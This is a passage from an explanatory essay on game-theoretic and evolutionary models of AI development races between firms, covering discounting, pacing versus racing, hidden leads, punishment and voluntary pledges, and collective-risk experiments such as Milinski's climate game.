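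Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round, and lies between 0 and 1. If both hold back forever, each gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player that races gets 5 at once but only 1 in each later round, because the other player now races too:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as racing if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For other payoffs, the minimum δ is (T − R)/(T − P).

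This threat is credible, meaning a player would want to carry it out. Against a rival that will race forever, racing brings 1 per round and restraint brings 0. For the same reason, racing in every round from the start is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, so patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The players must also not know which round is the last. If they did, both would race in that round, since nobody could retaliate afterwards. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In experiments, though, people often hold back until near the end. If the game has a fixed chance of ending after each round, no player can be sure that the current round is the last. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) treats that chance as discounting in a game that never ends.

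### A disaster that ends the game

A disaster also ends the game, but the players may be able to prevent it. Suppose that in any round where at least one player races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster just after the players collect their payoffs. After a disaster, both get 0 in every later round.

Permanent restraint is still worth 3/(1 − δ). But once a race has started, the players survive each round with a probability of only 0.8, so a player that starts one gets

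5 + 0.8δ + (0.8δ)² + … = 5 + 0.8δ/(1 − 0.8δ).

The two values are equal when 3.2δ² − 5.8δ + 2 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.46. Players can therefore be slightly less patient and still hold back.

If the 20% danger is present in every round, whatever the players do, each round of delay multiplies a payoff by 0.8δ instead of δ, including the payoffs from restraint. The condition becomes 0.8δ ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least 0.625.

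If only racing causes the danger, it lowers the value of a future in which players race but not of one in which they show restraint. An unavoidable danger lowers the value of both futures, so a player has less to lose by racing now.

The fall from 0.50 to 0.46 is small because the racer collects its 5 before disaster can strike, so it risks only later payoffs of 1 per round. Even if racing made disaster certain, the requirement would fall only to 0.40. But if the 20% chance of disaster came before the players collected the round's payoffs, the racer would risk the 5 as well, and the requirement would fall to 0.29.

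Punishing a rival by racing is now dangerous for the punisher too. The players could use a milder rule, under which they race for a few rounds after a defection and then return to restraint. These are the lowest discount factors that keep both players from racing, with disasters again coming after the payoffs:

| Length of punishment | No danger | 20% danger from racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | never enough | 0.77 |
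| One round | never enough | 0.56 |
| Two rounds | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Forever | 0.50 | 0.46 |

When racing risks disaster, fairly patient players hold back even without a threat of renewed racing, because a single round of racing puts every later payoff of 3 at risk. Punishing a player with two rounds of racing deters almost as well as racing forever, and it does less harm if a player mistakes restraint for racing. Two rounds of mistaken punishment carry a 36% chance of disaster, whereas endless racing makes disaster certain eventually.

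### Keeping pace with safety

In these games every round is the same, but a technology builds up over time, and so does knowledge of how to make it safe. Fudenberg and Koh model both processes in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds.

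The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The hazard rate depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. It is 0 at or below the threshold. It may jump just above the threshold and may then rise with distance, but never at an increasing rate. If the firms pause while they are above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold reaches the more capable firm's level.

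As before, until disaster strikes, a firm earns exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Because α is greater than β, both firms profit more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, which must be above α − β.

Two equally capable firms at the threshold can pace, meaning that both advance at speed g and stay exactly as capable as safety allows. Their profits then grow at rate g(α − β) without any danger. Relative to a firm's current profit, this is worth

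1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the hazard starts. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the hazard along the whole race in one number, the effective hazard h. This is the constant hazard rate that would make the race worth as much as it really is. Mutual racing is then worth

1/(r − (α − β) + h).

In their example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and h = 0.9. Mutual pacing is worth 0.400 and mutual racing 0.345.

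### Three regimes

Suppose first that each firm had to choose one speed and keep it forever. If the hazard rate is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the payoffs are

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| A races | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would race. But the firms in the model can respond to each other. If one stops pacing and races, the other sees it immediately and races too, so the first never builds up a lead. The first firm then gets 0.345 instead of 0.417, which is less than the 0.400 it would have got by continuing to pace.

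Fudenberg and Koh first study strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, not on how they got there. Under the racing strategy, a firm always races. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race below the threshold, pace at it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader either waits for the other firm or keeps racing, whichever is worth more to it.

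The effective hazard determines which of these strategies are equilibria:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and level firms at the threshold cannot pace forever |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

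The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to the speed of safety. If the danger they avoid is smaller than that, they prefer that both race. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a leader gives up by slowing alone. It is higher because the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profits. If the danger exceeds the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does.

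At h = 0.9, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose one firm is at the threshold and leads by 0.1. If it paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, the slowdown is worth 0.340 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing all along, because the short period of safety doesn't make up for the lost lead. If both pace after the rival has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370, so the leader gains by slowing down only if it expects its rival to join in.

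In September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that slowing down would be harder than endorsing it. In the middle regime, such pledges could help even without enforcement, by showing each firm which equilibrium its rivals expect.

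The pacing strategy doesn't lead to pacing from every starting point. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9, level firms that are more than about 0.06 above the threshold race forever, because they would lose too much growth waiting for safety to catch up and would be in danger while they waited. Racing firms cover that distance in about 0.12 units of time, so restraint has to begin early. A leader at the threshold also keeps racing if it is more than about 0.29 ahead, because waiting would give away too large a lead. In the one-shot model of Roussel and colleagues, where pausing did not let the laggard catch up, a large head start instead made the leader more willing to pause.

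### Why faster safety and patience help

When safety advances faster, pacing firms can grow faster too, so racing offers less extra growth. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1, both strategies are equilibria if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and pacing is the only equilibrium if g is above 0.55.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes a race less dangerous, because racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the loss of extra growth matters at least as much as this reduction in danger, so faster safety progress never favours racing. But it may not rule racing out. For example, if the hazard rate rises by 3 for each unit of distance, and α, β and r stay the same, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

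Patience helps when the danger grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rate starts at 0 and rises by about 6.4 per unit of distance, which gives the effective hazard of 0.9 at their discount rate of 3. A discount rate of 2 would raise the effective hazard to 1.12 and rule out racing, while a discount rate of 8 would lower it to 0.41 and rule out lasting pacing. Under a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect the regimes, because later stages are no more dangerous than early ones.

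Here the rival responds at once, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, where patience matters because the punishment comes a round after the gain.

### When the threat to race is credible

Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the whole history. Under their trigger strategy, both firms pace until either departs from the pacing path, and then both race forever.

The threat is credible if racing is the best response to a rival that races. If a firm in such a race gives up one unit of capability, its later profits fall by a factor of e^α, but the frontier may be one unit lower. Racing firms pull away from safety at speed 1 − g, so lowering the frontier by one unit is like delaying the danger by 1/(1 − g) units of time. If the hazard rate never exceeds λ, this raises the chance of surviving to a given date by a factor of at most e^(λ/(1 − g)). Racing is therefore the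 best response if λ is no more than (1 − g)α. At a constant hazard rate of 0.9, giving up one unit of capability cuts later profits by a factor of 7.4 and raises the chance of survival by a factor of at most 6.0, so the threat is credible.

When it is, firms that start level at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so remembering the past doesn't help them pace at lower levels of danger. No punishment can be worse than a mutual race, because a firm can always secure at least the value of that race by racing. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a threat to race forever is no longer credible, but the firms don't need it.

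Memory can also support taking turns, where one firm races while the other waits, and then they swap. This can work if the hazard is constant and in the middle regime, and if α is greater than the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. During its turn, a firm's profits then grow faster than danger and discounting reduce their value. Both firms can end up with more than they would get from pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing avoids.

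If h is below the lower cutoff and r + h is above (α² + β²)/(α − β), level firms at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium in which the firms' strategies are credible after any history. With α = 2 and β = 1, r + h would have to exceed 5, so this result doesn't apply at a discount rate of 3.

The other result limits the chance of disaster when r is above α and g is above 1/2. A firm can always secure the value of racing, but it may be able to secure more by pausing. Its rival then leads, and has a reason to hold back because a disaster would end its profits too. A higher guaranteed payoff later raises the payoff a firm can guarantee itself now, and repeating this argument gives a minimum payoff for each firm in every equilibrium. Too much danger would push payoffs below that minimum, so Fudenberg and Koh can calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date.

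That limit cannot rule out a full race in the middle regime, where mutual racing is an equilibrium. It can reduce the possible danger only when h is above (1 − g)α. Below that level, the theory does not guarantee that the firms will settle on the safer equilibrium.

### A hidden lead

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a lag, L. Until a model is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it affects neither profits nor danger.

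A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but since both have the same top speed, it never closes the gap. With g = 1/2 and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, this deviation is worth

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, that is 0.345, the value of a mutual race. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. It passes 0.400, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. Beyond that, a firm does better to cheat, even though it knows that a permanent race will follow. A smaller danger leaves less room for delay:

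| Constant hazard rate | Longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so these lags don't correspond to months or years. At a hazard rate of 1 or more, racing would not be worth the danger even if the rival never noticed.

Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could follow a firm's work from the inside. Disclosure can raise the danger when teams choose only once, but it helps here because a firm can respond to what it learns.

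Much depends on the assumption that undeployed models are harmless. Even firms that pace have internal models gL above the current safety threshold, which they deploy only when safety has caught up. If those models could cause a disaster before deployment, pacing would no longer be safe. A secret race would also be less attractive, because the danger would begin before the extra profits did.

### How fast news of a stop travels

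In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. Here firms have to discover that a rival has stopped, rather than that it has cheated. When one firm stops, the other learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the other keeps advancing, which reduces the profits of the firm that stopped and prolongs the danger.

In their main example, the discount rate r is 0.1, the hazard rate λ is a constant 1 while either firm is advancing, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. A race that never stops is worth about 1.18 times a firm's current profit. If both firms stop now, the danger ends and each gets 10. With immediate news, both would stop at once. With delayed news, racing forever is an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than

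(λ − α + β)/(rα),

which is 15 in this example. (At exactly 15, a firm is indifferent between stopping first and racing on.)

This requirement is very lenient, because at a hazard rate of 1 a disaster comes after one unit of time on average. At a delay of 15, the news has only a one in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping is still worthwhile because a safe outcome is so much better than a race. Even longer delays are tolerable when the danger is greater, but the news must arrive faster when players are more impatient or profit more from advancing.

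When the news is faster than this, the firms in the example always stop eventually, but each has a reason to hold out, because the second to stop can keep advancing until it hears the news. With fast news, the extra gain from stopping second is about 7.5 times the average delay, and each firm loses 7.5 per unit of time while both hold out. Neither firm should hold out long for so small a gain, so the extra time they spend racing shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

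### Rivals that might never stop

Fast news has a drawback if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and could be persuaded to stop.

If the average delay is 3, stopping immediately is an equilibrium for rational firms, and so is racing forever. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, racing forever is the only equilibrium. News then arrives soon enough that each firm prefers to keep advancing until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped, but if both wait for confirmation, neither stops.

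Below 0.56, news travels fast enough that stopping first is worthwhile if the rival is otherwise too likely to keep racing, because a rational rival will soon see the stop and follow. Even then, there may be equilibria in which two rational firms race forever with some probability, which could be as high as about 30% even with instant news. If each firm thought its rival had less than about a 4.7% chance of being rational, no speed of news would prevent a race.

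Better monitoring thus has different effects in the two papers. Seeing a rival's cheating sooner always makes pacing easier to sustain, because it reduces the lead a cheater can gain. When firms can see sooner that a rival has stopped, they have more reason to stop first, but also more reason to wait for the other to stop. The example requires little trust only because a safe outcome is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

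### Danger that remains after the race

In both papers, firms can escape the danger by stopping or by waiting for safety to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains forever at the level the most advanced technology has reached. Stopping then prevents only further increases in danger. In this case the firms stop once the proportional gain in profit from advancing is no greater than

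(the rate at which the hazard is rising)/(r + the current hazard).

Suppose that advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20% per unit of time and the hazard by 0.05, and that r = 0.1. At a current hazard of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.25, which is more than 0.20, so the firms stop. At a current hazard of 0.4, it is 0.10, so they continue. Firms that already face a high hazard expect little future profit, so they have less to lose by adding to the danger. For the same reason, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma required more patience when the danger was present in every round.

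A larger danger therefore favours restraint only if restraint can remove that danger. In practice restraint may not remove it, because a dangerous technology may remain in use, or in the hands of others, long after its developers have stopped improving it.

### Two firms that know the danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms, and the three regimes may change with more. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument that firms stop in time extends to more than two firms if each sees immediately when another stops, because every firm that stops can expect the remaining ones to follow. The paper's results on delayed news and on trust cover only two firms.

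So far, both firms have also known the hazard rate and agreed on it. If one firm underestimates it, restraint can end for both. With the numbers used above, suppose one firm believes the hazard rate is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second firm values a mutual race at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races whatever its rival does. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because it would only show the first firm sooner that its rival was racing.

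The model also assumes that firms know where the safety threshold lies. If two firms placed it differently, one could believe it was pacing while the other thought it was racing, and under a trigger strategy that disagreement would start a permanent race. A more forgiving strategy might prevent this, but it would also give a firm that was cheating more time to build a lead.

The formula also holds the speed of safety progress fixed. If safety researchers needed access to more advanced models, slower development could also delay reaching the threshold, and pacing would be worth less than the formula implies. Pacing could be worth more if firms could move staff and computing power from capability work to safety work.

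The firms in both papers, except those that never stop, calculate the value of every possible future and choose accordingly. Players who cannot do this might instead copy others who do well.

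## Models in which players copy whatever succeeds

Evolutionary game theory studies populations of players who each follow a strategy, play against others, and occasionally copy someone with a higher payoff instead of working out their best choice. Strategies with high payoffs therefore spread, even if the players don't understand why they work.

Most evolutionary race models use the same copying rule. A player with payoff f₁ compares itself with a random player with payoff f₂ and adopts that player's strategy with probability

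1/(1 + exp(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

The selection strength, β, measures how closely players follow success. At β = 0, the chance of copying another player is 50% regardless of payoffs. If the other player earns 20 more, the chance is 55% at β = 0.01 and 88% at β = 0.1.

Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, which modellers call mutation. Without it, a population where everyone did the same thing could never change. If mutation is very rare, each new strategy dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The models then predict what share of the time, in the long run, everybody races or everybody shows restraint.

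### When racing spreads

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues apply this method to a race of W steps between two players. A careful player takes one step per round and pays a cost c for safety. A racer takes s steps per round (s > 1) and pays nothing. In every round the players split a market income b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they share if they tie. With probability p, a racer loses everything it has earned, and only that racer bears the loss.

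With W = 100, B = 10,000, s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.6, the average payoffs per round are as follows. Each cell gives the payoff of the player on the left.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 51 | 0.6 |
| Races | 61 | 30.8 |

Two careful players split the prize after 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round, plus 1 from the market after paying for safety. A player who races against a careful rival finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize. The racer earns 150 per round, plus 2.4 from the market, but keeps it only 40% of the time.

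This is a prisoner's dilemma. If half the population races, a racer earns 45.9 on average and a careful player earns 25.8, so racing spreads, even though everyone would earn more if nobody raced.

When the prize is this large, b and c hardly matter. In units of B/W, two careful players get 1/2 each and two racers get (1 − p)s/2 each. A lone racer gets (1 − p)s and its careful rival gets 0. Universal restraint therefore pays more than universal racing when

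1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, so p > 1 − 1/s.

To see which strategy prevails in a large population, compare their payoffs when half the players use each. The better one is risk-dominant, meaning it is more likely to take over a population of the other kind than the reverse. Restraint is risk-dominant when

1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, so p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these two limits, racing spreads even though it is against the players' common interest. For s = 1.5, Han and colleagues give the limits as 0.33 and 0.78. Including the market income and the cost of safety only moves the lower limit to 0.34. Below the lower limit, the game is a deadlock, meaning that racing spreads and is also better for the players collectively. Restraint spreads without intervention above the upper limit.

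The lower limit depends on counting payoffs per round, which rewards speed even when both players race. If only the size of the prize counted, two racers would always do worse than two careful players, and the zone would run from 0 to 2/3 regardless of the speed advantage.

In the upper part of the zone, above p = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 here, the game is a stag hunt, and a single racer in a careful population earns less than the others. At p = 0.7, racers earn more than careful players only once nearly a fifth of the population races. In a population of 100, a single racer has about a one in 1,100 chance of taking over at β = 0.1, and less than one in 10¹⁹ at β = 1. Racing still prevails in the long run, but a population that starts out careful and copies success closely would in practice stay careful.

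### Retaliation and more distant prizes

Han and colleagues also include conditional players, who show restraint in the first round and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, these players do no better than those who always show restraint. They fall behind in the first round and never catch up, just as Fudenberg and Koh's firms never catch up with a rival that has built up a hidden lead.

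More players widen the zone, because a single racer can take the prize from any number of careful rivals. With N players, the upper limit becomes

1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

With five players and s = 1.5, that is 0.94. The lower limit stays at 0.33.

When the prize is far away, the problem can reverse, with players taking too little risk. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so market income and the cost of safety determine the outcome. With b = 4 and c = 1, two careful players earn 1 each per round, while two racers earn 2(1 − p) each. Racing therefore pays everyone more when p is below 0.5, but conditional players prevail over racers once p exceeds 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking when p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

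That result depends on a questionable detail of the payoff formula, which assigns conditional players no risk when they match a racer, even though they then skip precautions in every round but the first. If they bore the same risk as the racer, they would prevail only above 0.5, and the gap would disappear.

Monitoring causes excessive caution more reliably. If racers have a 50% chance in each round of being caught taking shortcuts and losing that round's income, restraint prevails even when p is 0, although racing would give every player a higher payoff at any p below 1/3. All these comparisons leave out harm to outsiders, so racing can count as beneficial in the models even when it would be bad for the public.

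### Uneven networks

In the models so far, any player could meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places players on networks, where they compete with their neighbours and copy only them. On a grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results hardly change. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most players have few, there is much less racing in the dilemma zone of a short race.

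The best-connected players, or hubs, tend to be careful in short races, and other players copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues forced hubs to always be careful, racing fell sharply in the dilemma zone. It fell more gradually where the risk was low and racing gave everyone a higher payoff. In a long race, making only the largest hub (0.1% of the population) permanently careful was usually enough to make everyone careful, even where racing would have given higher payoffs.

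These effects come largely from adding up a player's payoffs from all its races, which gives hubs high totals and makes other players more likely to copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each total by the number of neighbours, the networks behaved much like a grid. The advice to regulate the best-connected firms first therefore assumes that firms copy the biggest firm, whether or not it earns more per contest.

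### Punishment, reward and voluntary pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful players can punish a rival that raced in the previous round by slowing it down, for example by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge. Doing so also slows the player who punishes.

Suppose s = 1.5 and punishment takes 1.125 off both players' speeds. The punisher stalls and the racer still wins, but after 264 rounds instead of 67. Punishers then prevail over racers when p is above 0.56, whereas careful players who never punish need p above 0.78. If punishment brings both players to a halt, the racer never wins a prize against a punisher, and punishers prevail throughout the dilemma zone. Punishment can therefore work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the racer. But in a population where nobody races,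 careful players who never punish do as well as punishers. If they replace the punishers by chance, racing can return.

Punishment that slows the punisher a little and the racer a lot creates the opposite problem. If the punisher loses 0.3 in speed and the racer loses 1, the punisher overtakes the racer and wins. Punishers can then dominate even at p = 0.1, where two racers would earn 35% more than two careful players. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

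Rewards, unlike punishment, do not hold back racing that is worth the risk. A rewarding player gives up some of its own speed to make a careful rival faster. If it gives up 1.5 and the rival gains 3, two rewarding players each move at 2.5, faster than a racer, and they prevail over racers when p is above 0.44. But careful players who give no rewards do even better, because they receive the help without giving up any speed, so rewarding players stay rare. Where the risk is low, racers then replace those careful players. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually works better than rewards, unless the giver sacrifices a lot of speed and the rival gains much more than that. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when it is clearly dangerous.

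Voluntary pledges need no such estimate of the danger. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two players can agree before the race to be careful. The agreement holds only if both sign, and only a player who breaks it risks punishment.

The most useful strategy in the dilemma zone is to sign, keep the agreement if the rival signs too, punish a rival that breaks it, and race if the rival refuses. Because this player races from the first round against a rival that refuses, it doesn't fall behind as the conditional player does. Leaving aside the small cost of the agreement, it prevails over players who refuse and race when

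1/2 + (1 − p)s/2 > (1 − p)s/2 + (1 − p)s/2, so p > 1 − 1/s.

This is exactly the level of risk above which players earn more if all of them show restraint. Below it, players who refuse to sign prevail, which is the better outcome judged by the players' own earnings.

The agreement still needs enforcement. A player that signs and then races gets the full advantage of racing alone unless someone punishes it, and such cheats persist when punishment is inefficient. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results. These models also assume that a player always sees its rival's last move.

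### When the whole group bears the loss

*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, explains why it treats risk in a race as mostly private by contrasting AI races with climate policy. In climate policy, countries hesitate to pay for a common target and all of them bear the risk, whereas the winner of an AI race gains a large advantage over the others. The players' incentives do differ, but that doesn't show that a disaster would leave the losers unharmed.

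*Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models a risk of disaster that players share. In one of its examples, players meet in groups of six, and each can contribute a tenth of its wealth. If at least three contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, the whole group loses everything with probability r.

A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other five players contribute. If a share x of the population contributes, the chance of this is 10x²(1 − x)³, so contributing pays when

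10x²(1 − x)³ × r > 0.1.

The chance is never higher than about 0.35, so contributions die out if r is below 0.29. Above that, the outcome depends on how many players contribute at the start:

| Risk, r | Share of contributors needed at the start | Share that then lasts | Groups that reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| 1 | 12% | 74% | 95% |

Contributors never take over completely, because when most players contribute, one more contribution is seldom needed. In small populations, random errors can carry the players past the starting barrier. Santos and Pacheco find that when the risk is high, a population of 50 has a majority of contributors most of the time, however many it started with.

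Cooperation is harder in large groups because a single contribution is less likely to decide the outcome. If half the group must contribute, the risk has to exceed 0.23 in a group of four, 0.42 in a group of twelve and 0.86 in a group of 48. Santos and Pacheco therefore recommend many local agreements rather than one global summit. They also find that uneven networks of groups raise the share of contributors.

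The advice on small groups assumes that a group is safe once it reaches its own target. If one reckless group could ruin all the others, as in a race with a single shared disaster, everyone's safety would still depend on all the players, even if they were divided into small groups.

In several later models, the risk of disaster changes with what players do. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that most earlier work held risk fixed while behaviour changed. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), risk, cost and cooperation all affect one another. Low risk and low-cost cooperation can sustain each other, but universal free-riding at maximum risk is always a possible outcome, and which outcome occurs depends partly on the starting point.

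*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) studies a game that is closer to a race, because each defector adds to the danger. With d defectors, the chance of a disaster is 1 − ρ^d. If ρ = 0.9, the first defector adds 10 percentage points and the fifth adds 6.6, so a player's restraint prevents less harm when more of the others defect, much as in Conitzer's flammable house. Once enough players cooperate, a protective measure reduces the danger for everyone, including the defectors. A measure that removes 80% of the danger also removes 80% of the harm done by one more defector. Players therefore have a strong reason to cooperate when the group is just short of the quorum, but less reason once it has been reached.

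### Waiting until the last moment

When players can contribute over several rounds, they can wait for others to go first. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated groups of six that needed to collect 60 units in total. Each player started with 20 units and could give up to two in each of ten rounds. Players could respond to the sum collected so far, and success was measured by average payoff over many games.

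Contributions soon vanished when the risk was low, but more than 80% of groups reached the target when it was high. The dominant pattern in the high-risk case was to give nothing for five rounds, then the maximum for the last five. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) explain this delay in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*. A player that has given nothing by the halfway point can no longer give more than its fair share of 10. It can't make up for others who give too little, so they must contribute or face the loss.

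Larger groups needed a higher risk before anyone contributed. Uncertainty about the target also reduced the success rate, in one case from 95% to 80%, and greater uncertainty cut it to 50%. Players contributed early rather than late when early contributions earned interest. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, however, concludes that players should not delay. Waiting is safe only if the disaster cannot happen before the last round.

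Hilbe and colleagues asked whether extra rounds help, given that players use them to delay contributing. Their simplest game has two players, one round and a target that is met if each player gives half their wealth. Giving half is better than giving nothing when the share of players who give half is above (1 − r)/r, where r is the risk of disaster if the target is missed. This threshold is 67% at r = 0.6 but only 11% at r = 0.9. Average payoffs are lowest at intermediate risks, where failure already causes large losses but the danger is too small to get most players to contribute.

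With a second round, a player can wait and give only if the other gave first, and many more populations then learn to reach the target. In larger simulations, extra rounds helped most at intermediate risks and in big groups. The early rounds matter because contributions in them prompt conditional players to join in, although successful players learn to delay and give little early once cooperation is common.

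### What sharing the risk changes

In both kinds of model, a higher risk favours restraint and more players make it harder. The main difference is that one player's contribution can save the whole group in a collective-risk dilemma, whereas restraint in the private-risk race protects only the player who shows it.

In Han and colleagues' model, sharing the setback hardly affects short races because a disaster destroys so little. A careful player with a racing rival has already lost the prize, so a shared disaster takes only its small market income. The effect would be larger if each victim also lost an amount equal to the prize. With s = 1.5, racing would then spread against the common interest when p is between 0.11 and 0.33 if only racers are victims, and between 0.11 and 0.47 if everyone is. Sharing the loss widens the range because caution no longer protects a player whose rival races.

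Long races show the same effect even without the extra loss. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no monitoring, players who always show restraint prevail over racers when p is above 0.64 under private risk, but only when it is above 0.74 under shared risk. In both cases, universal restraint gives a higher payoff than universal racing when p is above 0.5. Private-risk models of this kind therefore tend to make restraint look easier than it would be if a disaster could harm everyone.

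### A disaster that can happen only once

Players can learn by copying when they see the results of many games. The models assume even more information, because players compare average payoffs that weight every possible disaster by its true probability. Real players see only what has happened so far. Under private risk, that would at least include some racers' failures. If one disaster would ruin everyone, players would have no earlier failures to learn from, and nobody would be left to copy after it happened.

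Copying whatever has succeeded so far can remove the danger's influence on players' choices entirely. In the race with p = 0.6, racers in a population split evenly between racers and careful players earn 45.9 on average when the risk of disaster is included, but about 115 if every race so far has gone well. Careful players earn 25.8. Players who copied what they saw would race at any level of risk, so the range in which racing spreads against the common interest would extend from 0.33 to 1. Smaller accidents could correct this, but only if they happened often enough and players could infer from them how likely the disaster was.

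Mutation also becomes dangerous. In these models, a population can try racing, do badly and return to restraint. But if each trial carried a 1% chance of ending the game for everyone, the population would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trials. The share of time a population spends being careful in the long run is then a poor guide to its prospects, because the game may end before the long run is reached.

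People can fear a disaster they have never seen, but players who only copy success cannot. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) adds some of this foresight by letting players value future outcomes and comparing their patience with the time that collapse and recovery take. Models in which players learn from repeated games may also poorly describe groups that face a danger only once. When Hilbe and colleagues compared their simulations with laboratory groups in which each person had played a single game, people delayed their contributions less than the simulated players did.

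## Experiments in which a group can lose everything together

Hilbe and colleagues compared their simulated players with people who had played a collective-risk dilemma in a laboratory. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced that game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players, anonymous to one another, start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, all players keep the money they have left. If it holds less, they lose that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the condition. Players never get their payments back. If the group reached the target, the experimenters spent the payments on a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

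Paying is the equivalent of restraint in this game, because it costs the player something and protects everybody.

### What the players stand to gain

If every player pays the fair share of €2 per round, each is left with €20. If nobody pays, each has €40 but may lose it, which leaves an average of €4, €20 or €36, depending on the risk of loss.

A player may also have to decide whether to cover what others have not paid. Suppose the group will reach the target only if this player pays x in total. Paying leaves 40 − x for certain, and paying nothing leaves 40(1 − r) on average, where r is the risk of loss. So the player should pay if x is at most 40r.

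| Risk of loss | Left if all pay a fair share | Average if nobody pays | Most a player should pay | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €36 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €4 | 0 of 10 |

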